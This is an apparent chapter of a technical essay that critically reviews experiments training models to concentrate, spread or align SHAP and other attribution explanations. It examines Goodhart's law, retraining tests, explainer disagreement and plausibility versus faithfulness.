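A score that sometimes misleads could still be worth optimising if it were right often enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when this is so with a simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

$M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. For SHAP, $G$ would be how well people understand a candidate model, and $M$ would be an attribution score, with its sign set so that higher is better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the candidates with the highest $M$ and study how $G$ changes as the selection becomes stricter. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

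The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If goal and error both follow a normal distribution, large errors are rare, so stricter selection keeps improving the goal, though the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top candidates slowly fades. With a bounded goal and an exponential error, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the goal improves up to a point, after which more optimisation neither helps nor harms it.

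If the error follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, and the goal is bounded, optimisation can first improve the goal and then return it to where it would be with no selection. The top candidates then score highly because of enormous errors, and their quality is no better than average. Heavy tails don't cause this problem if large values of the goal are more common than large errors. In that case, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top candidates.

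El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. A developer who keeps the best of fifty models is selecting the top 2%, and the same formula would require a correlation of about 0.9998 for that.

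It is unclear how well this rule fits attribution scores. Entropy lies between 0 and $\ln d$, so if the goal is also bounded, the error cannot have a heavy tail. The independence assumption is a bigger worry. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without it, the damage to the goal can be unlimited, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal. A developer who folds ten inputs into an unexplained index breaks this assumption, because the same step perfects the entropy and hides the inputs from the applicant.

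## Experiments that train a model for concentrated or spread-out SHAP values

A developer can influence a model's outputs on hybrid inputs by adding an attribution score to the training objective. Some researchers have done this to concentrate most of the credit on a few features, and others to spread it out.

### From SHAP values to a training penalty

Training adjusts a model to make a loss as small as possible. Saadallah's loss combines prediction error with an entropy penalty and a stability penalty, weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The entropy penalty is the average of the SHAP entropies $H(x_i)$ of the $N$ training cases:

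$$L_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{H(x_1) + H(x_2) + \dots + H(x_N)}{N}$$

With $\phi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of feature $j$ in case $i$, and $M$ for the number of features, the stability penalty is

$$L_{\text{stability}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{i'\neq i}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\phi_{ij}-\phi_{i'j}\right|$$

This is twice the average difference between two cases' SHAP values for the same feature. In principle, each training step computes the predictions and their SHAP values, adds up the three terms, and changes the model to lower the total.

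Finding that direction is straightforward for a neural network. *VisFIS* (2022), a method for controlling which parts of an image a network relies on, uses the fact that estimated SHAP values solve a weighted regression:

$$\tilde e = (S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W Y$$

Each row of $S$ records which features one altered input keeps, $W$ holds the weights of those inputs, and $Y$ holds the model's outputs for them. Only $Y$ depends on the model, so each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the outputs with fixed coefficients. The outputs change smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can also lower a penalty on the SHAP values.

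Saadallah used LightGBM, which adds decision trees to a model one at a time. It fits each new tree to the derivatives of the loss with respect to the current predictions. For squared error, the derivative is proportional to the prediction minus the target. A SHAP penalty has no such simple derivative, because SHAP values also depend on the trees' predictions for hybrid inputs. Saadallah writes that the procedure computes the total loss after each round and then updates the parameters to minimise it, but gives no derivative or other rule for the update. The penalty may therefore have influenced how every tree was fitted, or only the choice between finished models.

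The rule for setting the weights is also puzzling. Saadallah picks $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data) to minimise the combined loss. Neither penalty can be negative, so a larger weight never lowers the combined loss of a given model. Taken literally, the rule pushes the weights towards zero.

### What happened to the scores

The experiments use ten public datasets of 442 to 20,640 cases each. Five are for regression, such as predicting concrete strength, and five are for classification, such as credit approval. Saadallah reports averages for each group.

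| | Plain LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | | | |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.885 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.920 |
| SHAP entropy | 1.83 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Top-k concentration | 0.855 | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| **Regression** | | | |
| RMSE (lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 | 17.02 |
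| R² (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SHAP entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Top-k concentration | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

F1 and AUC measure how well a model separates the classes, RMSE gives the typical size of a prediction error, and R² is the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for. All four held steady or improved slightly. The improvements are hard to interpret because Saadallah gives no error ranges and describes tuning only the SHAP-guided model. The average RMSE also mixes errors in different units, so the datasets with the largest numbers dominate it.

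The entropy changes are also modest. In classification, the penalty lowered entropy from 1.83 to 1.65, which is equivalent to spreading credit equally over about 5.2 features instead of 6.2. In regression, the equivalent number of features fell only from 3.2 to 3.1.

Saadallah concludes, without testing any human participants, that the method makes models more interpretable. The evidence is that entropy fell and top-k concentration rose. But training penalised entropy directly, and top-k concentration is another measure of the same property, so both changes would be expected if the penalty worked, whether or not the explanations became clearer.

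The decision tree helps check whether lower entropy means a model is easier to understand. Many people would agree that one small tree is easier to follow than hundreds of boosted ones. In classification, the tree has the lowest entropy of the six models Saadallah compared, well below the SHAP-guided one. But in regression, it has higher entropy than either version of LightGBM. If entropy tracked interpretability, a single tree would be easier to understand than a boosted model for classifying mushrooms but harder for predicting the strength of concrete.

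Stability fell slightly in both groups, although the training penalised instability. Saadallah describes the classification result as higher than every baseline except plain LightGBM, but in the results table it is higher only than the decision tree's. CatBoost, XGBoost and random forest, which also combine many trees, all scored higher. The paper has no formula for the reported stability score, which rises as explanations become more stable, so it is unclear how the score relates to the penalty.

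### What the stability penalty rewards

Saadallah's stability penalty compares all pairs of cases, not just similar ones, so it penalises a model for explaining a rich applicant differently from a poor one. The penalty falls as the attributions depend less on the input.

Efficiency limits how far this can go. The differences between two cases' SHAP values must add up to the difference between their predictions, and therefore

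$$\sum_{j}\left|\phi_{ij}-\phi_{i'j}\right| \ge \left|f(x_i)-f(x_{i'})\right|$$

So the penalty has a floor that depends on how much the predictions vary. For the earlier model $f = 4a + 2b$, with all four cases equally likely, the penalty is 4 and the floor is 3.33. The whole gap comes from one pair of cases, (1,0) and (0,1). Their SHAP values are (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which differ by 6 in total, while their predictions differ by only 2. A user would want an explanation to show that the two cases get similar predictions for opposite reasons, but the penalty discourages this.

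To get below the floor, training has to make the predictions more alike. The task loss resists this, because it rewards predictions that vary as much as the targets do. Suppose the targets equal the original outputs, and training can only shrink every prediction towards the average of 3, multiplying its distance from the average by $s$. The squared error is then $5(1-s)^2$ and the penalty is $4s$, so the best compromise is

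$$s = 1 - 0.4\lambda_2$$

With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, every prediction moves a fifth of the way to the average. The entropy stays at 0.64 because shrinking all the SHAP values by the same factor leaves their shares unchanged.

Mild shrinkage can make a model more accurate on new data, which may explain some of the small gains in the table. Saadallah also offers two plots as confirmation of stability, which show that the penalty reduced the variance of SHAP values on a dataset about aircraft wing noise. Shrinkage may explain this too, because flatter predictions would reduce that variance. A penalty that compared only close neighbours would match the stated aim better, since neighbours usually have similar targets.

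### Training in the opposite direction

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, wanted explanations to give away less. They trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to forecast a household's total electricity use from the readings of individual appliances. If the explanations regularly show the kettle and television dominating on winter evenings, an outsider who sees them can work out when people are at home. The researchers therefore penalised entropy for straying from a target $\alpha$, which they set to encourage an even spread:

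$$\text{total loss} = \text{mean squared error} + \lambda(\alpha - H)^2$$

They trained separate models for three British homes. For comparison, they trained an ordinary LSTM and one with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the data.

| | Ordinary LSTM | Trained for high entropy | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House 1: entropy | 5.99 | 6.03 | 5.27 |
| House 1: mean absolute error | 0.124 | 0.138 | 0.151 |
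| House 2: entropy | 5.34 | 6.22 | 4.41 |
| House 2: mean absolute error | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| House 3: entropy | 6.58 | 6.60 | 5.57 |
| House 3: mean absolute error | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.136 |

The penalty raised entropy substantially only in House 2, where the error rose by 12%. Entropy barely changed in the other two houses, while the error rose by 11% in House 1 and fell by 15% in House 3. Sharma and colleagues report better accuracy than both alternatives, but in every house at least one alternative had a smaller error. Each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so differences of this size could partly be luck.

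These entropies can't be compared with Saadallah's. If each of the nine appliances counted as one feature, the maximum would be only $\ln 9$, or 2.20, so the calculation presumably treats each appliance's reading at each time step as a separate feature.

The abstract also says that explanations remain faithful to the model, but the paper reports no measurement of fidelity, and the researchers list the balance between privacy and fidelity as future work. The House 2 network may have learned to rely on more appliances, or it may have learned to divide the same reliance among readings from neighbouring hours, which are likely to be correlated.

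One paper calls low entropy interpretable, while another raises entropy and describes the loss of accuracy as minor. Both still assume that readers learn more from a concentrated explanation. If they are right, spreading out the SHAP values hides the household's routine from the residents as well as from the snooper, although residents may want different information from the chart. Neither paper tested what anyone could learn from the explanations.

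The two papers cast more doubt on the idea that low entropy reveals something about the task, such as that only a few features matter, because entropy also depends on a penalty that the developer chose. But the papers use different data and different kinds of model, so they can't show how much a developer could change the entropy on a single task.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* had already made that comparison in 2021. The networks consist of small modules that each take a few inputs, usually two to four, and calculate their Shapley values exactly. The final layer contains one attribution per feature, and the network adds these up to make its prediction, so it needs no separate explainer. The researchers tried two penalties on this layer. The $\ell_1$ penalty applies to the sum of the absolute attributions and pushes many of them to zero. The $\ell_\infty$ penalty applies to the largest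 absolute attribution and stops any one feature from dominating, which they suggest for systems where an attacker might tamper with a sensor.

On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the $\ell_1$ penalty raised the sparsity of the attributions from 0.21 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at 96.0%. The $\ell_\infty$ penalty made the attributions more even. The standard deviation of the absolute attributions, divided by their mean, fell from 2.04 to 1.28, and accuracy was 95.7%. On a yeast dataset with eight features, this ratio was 1.05 without a penalty, 1.23 with $\ell_1$ and 0.77 with $\ell_\infty$. Accuracy was 58.7% without a penalty and 59.2% with either one. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

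Training on the same data could therefore make the attributions either more concentrated or more spread out with almost no loss of accuracy. On the breast cancer data, the $\ell_\infty$ penalty made the attributions more even by one measure but doubled their sparsity to 0.43, so whether it concentrated them depends on the measure.

### When a penalty really simplifies the model

The best argument for these penalties is that they can make a model depend on fewer features, so a doctor could order fewer tests and an applicant would have fewer things to check. Penalties can change what a model learns. In *RKHS-SHAP*, for example, Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) limited the SHAP values of chosen features during training to make models fairer or less sensitive to changes in one input.

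The strongest evidence for a concentration penalty comes from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained neural networks to predict patients' ten-year survival from 35 medical features. They computed attributions with expected gradients, which later SHAP software uses to approximate SHAP values. The penalty was lower when the features' average absolute attributions had a higher Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The researchers used only 100 patients to train each network and 100 to tune it, and they repeated the experiment 200 times with new samples.

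The penalised networks had more concentrated attributions than networks with conventional weight penalties, and they predicted survival more accurately for the rest of the roughly 13,000 patients. The objection to Saadallah's result also applies to the concentration result, because the training targeted concentration, but it doesn't apply to the accuracy result. With so little training data, a network can easily fit noise in unimportant features, so a penalty that stops it from using them should help it predict survival for new patients.

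Spreading credit out can also help. In the same paper, Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, using a penalty that gave related genes similar credit. This spread credit among genes that an ordinary network might have ignored, and it improved accuracy. The improvement disappeared when they scrambled the information about which genes are related, so it came from biological knowledge and not just from having a penalty. A comparable control for Saadallah's experiment would reward high entropy instead of low entropy, with the same weight. If accuracy rose just as much, concentration would not be the reason.

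*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) tested attribution penalties on synthetic data with a feature that indicated one class in training and the opposite class in validation. An ordinary network relied on this feature and got the validation cases exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0. Penalties that kept attribution away from the feature prevented this, although two of them made training unstable and never reached the best performance. Saadallah also credits SHAP penalties with reducing reliance on spurious correlations, but did not test this by planting a misleading feature.

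Low entropy alone doesn't show that a model uses few features. Saadallah's penalty averages the entropy of individual cases, so a model with ten features could have all of its attribution on a different feature in each tenth of the cases. Every explanation would then have an entropy of 0, although the model needs all ten features. The Gini penalty avoids this by averaging the attributions over patients before measuring how concentrated they are.

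A network with sparse attributions is also not necessarily simpler. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) compared a standard penalty on a model's weights with adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs altered to cause errors. In logistic regression, both methods made attributions sparser to a similar degree. In deep networks, adversarial training worked much better, and the researchers concluded that sparse attributions there do not necessarily reflect sparse weights.

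### Removing features and retraining

A direct test of the defence is to remove the features with little credit, retrain the model, and see what changes. This adapts an existing test of explanations, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes in two versions. Remove-and-retrain deletes the most credited features and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random deletions. Keep-and-retrain keeps only the most credited features and checks whether the model can still learn. Because the new model trains on the reduced data, the result does not depend on how the original model reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

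For a SHAP penalty, the test could run as follows:

1. Train a plain model and a penalised model on the same data.
2. Rank each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and delete those with the least credit.
3. Retrain each model from scratch several times, and do the same after deleting equally many random features.
4. Compare accuracy, and also compare individual predictions with those of the original model.

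If the penalised model had stopped using the deleted features, its successor should be about as accurate and make mostly the same predictions. But if the features still mattered, for instance through effects that cancel out in their SHAP values, accuracy or predictions should change. The plain model is an essential control, because if its low-credit features are just as easy to remove, the penalty did not make the model any simpler in practice.

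Retraining without a feature shows whether the remaining features are enough to make the prediction, not whether the original model used the deleted one. In the mortgage example, the models $a$ and $ab$ have entropies of 0 and 0.69, but deleting $b$ and retraining gives a perfect model in both cases. Replacing $b$ with values from other applicants, without retraining, can distinguish the two models, because it never changes the output of $a$ but sometimes changes that of $ab$. This check uses hybrids, so it shows how the formula works, not how the model behaves on real applicants.

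Retraining is practical for tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) retrained models on an income dataset of 45,222 people and a credit dataset of 30,000, after replacing up to half of the features with their averages. The result can depend on how features are ranked. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that ranking image regions by signed attribution can leave strongly negative regions in place, and their outline then reveals the object to the retrained model. Ranking by absolute value instead lowered accuracy to 6% below the result for random deletion, as expected if the explanation had found the important regions.

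Recent results show that a single retraining comparison can easily mislead. In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied a network that identifies crops from satellite images with ten spectral bands (ranges of wavelengths). They trained it without a SHAP penalty. They then ranked the bands by Shapley value and retrained the network on the top five and on the bottom five, with five random seeds for each.

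The ranking did very well on the ordinary deletion score, with an area under the curve of 0.08 against 0.26 for a random order. Yet a network retrained on the bottom five bands scored 0.905, compared with 0.889 for the top five and 0.911 for all ten. A score of 1 means that the predicted and true crop areas match perfectly.

Tahiliani and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the ranking from a second network. This network had the same code, random seed and accuracy as the first, but small differences in GPU calculations had led training to a different solution. Its top five bands were the same as the first network's except for one. This time the top five scored higher than the bottom five, 0.905 to 0.898. In a version of the task with 18 crops instead of seven, neither half of the ranking was significantly better.

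This is probably because the bands overlap. Three combinations of them capture 98.4% of the variation in all ten, so many sets of five contain nearly the same information. On data like these, a penalised model would probably pass the retraining test whichever features its penalty had pushed down. The test therefore needs random deletions and several training runs for comparison.

*TopoSHAP* (2026) measured the gap between the two kinds of importance more directly. The researchers worked with networks that can pass information along six types of connection, and trained a separate network for each of the 64 possible combinations, in 12 settings with three seeds each. They calculated Shapley values for the connection types from these results, and compared them with Shapley values calculated by switching off connections in one trained network. The correlation between the two sets of values was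 only 0.23. Part of the gap may come from using different data and scoring for each set.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually accompanied one class, and trained image classifiers with penalties for attribution outside the pictured object. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the shortcut no longer predicted the class, the penalties improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. They acted on gradients, a simpler kind of attribution than SHAP values, so this is indirect evidence about SHAP penalties.

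None of these studies retrained a model that had been penalised for high SHAP entropy. Saadallah's datasets have at most 30 features, so retraining on them would take little compute. It could show whether the fall from about 6.2 to 5.2 features' worth of credit in classification means the model can do without a feature it previously needed.

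## Experiments that train for agreement between explainers or with human annotations

A concentration penalty depends only on the shape of an explanation. Researchers have also trained models to produce explanations that match a reference, such as a second explainer's output or a person's annotations of which parts of an input should matter. This seems closer to what users want than low entropy, because people tend to trust an explanation that another method confirms or that an expert would give.

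### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues call it the "disagreement problem" when explainers conflict over the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 24 said that the raw numbers from different explainers aren't comparable. Their six agreement measures therefore compare only which features rank highest, the order of the features and the signs of their attributions.

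The table applies the measures to an invented loan application. SHAP gives income +0.4, debt −0.3, age +0.2 and savings +0.1, while LIME gives income −0.5, age +0.3, debt −0.2 and savings +0.1. The first four measures use the top three features by absolute size.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features on both lists in the same position | 0.33 |
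| Sign agreement | Features on both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features on both lists with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orderings of all four features | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both explainers put in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how agreement is measured. A developer could report perfect feature agreement even though the explainers contradict each other on whether income helped the applicant.

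Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on real data. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

They also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

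In some of these conflicts, both explainers are correct but measure different things. Take $f = 4a + 2b$ again, but let $a$ and $b$ be any numbers, and suppose $a$ is 0.1 above its average and $b$ is 1 above. An explainer that reports slopes gives 4 and 2, so it ranks $a$ first. SHAP multiplies each slope by the distance from the average and gives 0.4 and 2, so it ranks $b$ first.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends some checks before calling a difference between two explanation methods a disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output with the same features, value function and background, and sampling error should be small. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to dependence and interactions between features, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

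A developer could also easily raise agreement without changing the model, by reporting only a pair of explainers that tend to agree. Some pairs of gradient-based explainers agreed consistently in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues. Explainers can also agree on a feature that the model should not be using. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations for poultry disease detection, warns that constant background artefacts may receive high agreement and so look like reliable evidence.

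### A training penalty for disagreement

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues trained neural networks to make two explainers agree. Their consensus loss rewards two kinds of correlation between the explainers' outputs:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\left[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\right]$$

Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation between the attributions themselves, and $s$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares their rankings by absolute size. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\mu$ sets the mix. (The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations, which would reward disagreement if taken literally.)

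Each correlation misses some disagreements. The attributions (10, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2) have a Pearson correlation above 0.999, although the second and third features swap places. If features are ranked by magnitude, the attributions (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, −1) have a perfect rank correlation, although every sign is reversed. The researchers mostly used $\mu = 0.75$, which gives more weight to the rank correlation. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful derivative, so the researchers used a smooth approximation in training.

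Training also needs derivatives of the explainers, so the researchers chose two that work with gradients, the slopes of the model's output with respect to its features. Plain gradients give the slope at the case itself, and integrated gradients average the slopes along a straight path to it. If the two match everywhere, the model should be closer to linear. The loss did not use LIME or SHAP, so agreement between them was a fairer test than the measure used in training.

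The experiments used three datasets, each with two classes and six or seven features. On California Housing, the penalty raised pairwise rank agreement between the two explainers in the loss from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was in the loss. LIME and SHAP also agreed more on all three datasets as $\lambda$ increased.

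The table shows the drop in accuracy at $\lambda = 0.5$. The last two rows come from a separate test with useless features, described below.

| | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear model | 74.4% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, ordinary network | 79.1% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy, consensus network | 79.0% | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| Useless feature in SHAP's top five, ordinary network | 17.1% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
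| Useless feature in SHAP's top five, consensus network | 12.0% | 20.4% | 9.5% |

Accuracy falls by less than two percentage points on every dataset, but on California Housing the drop erases about half of the network's lead over a linear model. With the Pearson term alone, accuracy there fell to 80.3%, so the linear model would have been the better choice.

### How the penalty changed the model

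To test whether the penalty made networks more linear, the researchers repeatedly picked three random test cases and fitted a linear function to the network's output on the plane through them. On the Electricity data, the error of this fit fell as $\lambda$ increased, so the consensus networks were closer to linear.

This is better evidence of a change in the model than Saadallah's drop in entropy, because it doesn't rely on any explainer. The change could also help users, since SHAP values are easier to interpret correctly when a model has weaker interactions. But the planes consist of blends of three cases, and many of these blends may be unlike any real case, so the test doesn't show how much simpler the network became on the cases people use it for.

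Linearity doesn't fully explain the agreement either. The researchers used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make other networks about as linear, but agreement barely improved. This is less surprising given the example above, where slopes and SHAP values rank the features differently even though the model is exactly linear. The consensus loss must also have changed something else, which the experiments don't identify.

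The researchers also checked whether the explainers agreed because their outputs had become uninformative. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, retrained the networks, and counted how often an explainer's top five included at least one random feature. Ranking the features at random would give this result about 98% of the time. Training with the consensus loss usually lowered this rate. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it dropped from 43.1% to 0.1%.

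They concluded from this that the penalty does not corrupt explanations. The main exception is SHAP on California Housing, where the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. Either SHAP described the consensus network less well or the network had begun to use noise, and the test can't distinguish the two. The test is also easy to pass, because an explainer can rank the real features above noise and still get the order of the real features wrong.

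Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable, but argue that it may give people more trust in explanations and make the choice of explainer matter less. They did not test whether people make better judgements about the consensus networks, so the higher agreement could increase trust without increasing understanding.

### Attributions that people approve of

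An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws this distinction and warns that when explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing attributions with regions people marked as relevant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that these marks don't depend on the model, so a faithful explanation can score badly, as in the earlier example of the cow and the grass.

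Training on the marks could remove this conflict by changing the model to fit them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model, then constraining them should also constrain its behaviour. They added this term to the loss:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

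$A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant for case $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The term penalises a network whose output is sensitive to features marked irrelevant.

One of their tests used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the penalised network recovered that baseline accuracy.

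Another test joined measurements of iris flowers to a breast cancer dataset, so that either set of features could predict the class. Without the iris features, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, while a penalised network did almost as well as it did with them. In both tests, the researchers confirmed from predictions on altered data that the penalty had changed what the network relied on.

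The mortgage example shows why the altered data matter. Suppose a lender marks the credit file entry $b$ as irrelevant, and training turns the model $ab$ into $a$. The SHAP values change from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0), as the lender wanted, but every real applicant gets the same output as before. Predictions change only if applicants with a mortgage but no file entry appear. A test set with randomised squares contains this kind of new combination.

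Penalties of this sort, which Erion and colleagues call attribution priors, can also encode a general preference. For photographs, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, because speckled maps are hard to read. The maps became smoother and often showed the object's outline more clearly. The network was also more than twice as accurate as the ordinary network at high noise levels. On clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 93% to 85%, roughly doubling the network's errors.

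They had chosen the strongest smoothing that kept accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was still significant but modest. The penalty changed the model, but the claim that the smoother maps are more interpretable is based on how they look.

### Better maps and better predictions

If attribution priors work by directing a network to the right evidence, better attribution maps and better predictions should go together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They combined images from two collections so that 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one collection in training and from the other in testing. A network that learns to recognise the collection does badly on the test. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction the X-ray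 was taken from.

They compared ordinary training with five ways of using marked regions:

- Shuffling replaces the surroundings of the region with scrambled pixels during training.
- Activation matching penalises a network if its internal activity differs between the full image and the shuffled one.
- Adversarial training has a similar aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two versions apart.
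- GradMask penalises gradients outside the region.
- The last method is the penalty from Ross and colleagues.

The overlap in the table compares the region with an equal number of pixels that have the highest gradient attributions. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
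|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps but predicted no better than chance. Activation matching gave the best predictions, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. For enlarged hearts, two methods improved both maps and predictions, but shuffling had the highest AUC without improving the maps. When the researchers removed the link between disease and collection, GradMask still raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

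Better maps did accompany better predictions on Viviano and colleagues' synthetic images, where the misleading feature was in a known place away from the real one. On X-rays, signs of the hospital or the viewing angle may also lie inside the marked region, where no penalty discourages the network from using them. The researchers caution that they used small samples and large shifts between training and test data. Even so, their results are a clear reason not to treat a good-looking map as proof that a network will work elsewhere.

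Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to the annotations. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied networks that answer questions about photographs. Such networks often learn which answers are common and ignore the picture, so the study used a test set whose common answers differ from those in the training data. HINT and SCR, two published methods that train networks to be sensitive to regions people considered relevant, had done well on this test set.

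Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human importance scores inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and then with random scores.

| Annotations used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, redrawn throughout training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The network without either method scored 40.1%, so nonsense annotations produced the whole gain. Accuracy on the training data fell by at least six points in every version, which suggests that the penalties worked by weakening the network's tendency to give common answers. A penalty that used no annotations and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero did about as well, reaching up to 48.9%.

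Human annotations did make the networks' most influential regions somewhat more relevant. But even with them, fewer than 30% of correct answers depended most on one of the three regions people considered most relevant. By contrast, the leukaemia experiment by Erion and colleagues passed a similar test that used scrambled gene relations.

### When a plausible explanation is informative

Plausibility can still help a user judge whether an answer is correct if the explanation is faithful. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal compared a network's accuracy on individual questions with the quality of its explanations. Among highly faithful explanations, the network's answer was correct about 90% of the time for the most plausible and about 12.5% of the time for the least plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. The researchers note that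 these patterns need not be causal.

A user can take a faithful but implausible map as a sign that an answer is probably wrong. Training for plausibility could remove that sign without fixing the fault. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a model designed to convince people serves different interests from theirs.

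The 2026 experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues show how much more an explanation map can change than the model's reliance on a shortcut does. The networks classified pieces of clothing, and the shortcuts included the coloured square, a matching background and a tint over the whole image. The researchers measured reliance directly by testing the networks on images containing only the clothing or only the shortcut.

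Penalties on attributions had the largest effect on the maps, but behaviour changed most when the same annotations were used to make extra training copies of the images with everything except the clothing removed. When the shortcut no longer predicted the class, training on these copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6, even though the researchers chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on that same test. The extra copies helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothing.

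Plausibility also improved less, and less consistently, for SHAP and LIME than for the gradient-based explainers most similar to the one used in training. A developer who trains with a gradient penalty and reports only gradient maps would therefore overstate the improvement.

In one case, the researchers combined all their training methods against a strong coloured-square shortcut. The network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing. Its maps also improved, but their faithfulness score fell for all the explainers. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did, so they no longer showed how much the square still mattered. The ordinary network's maps could score well on faithfulness because they highlighted the square.

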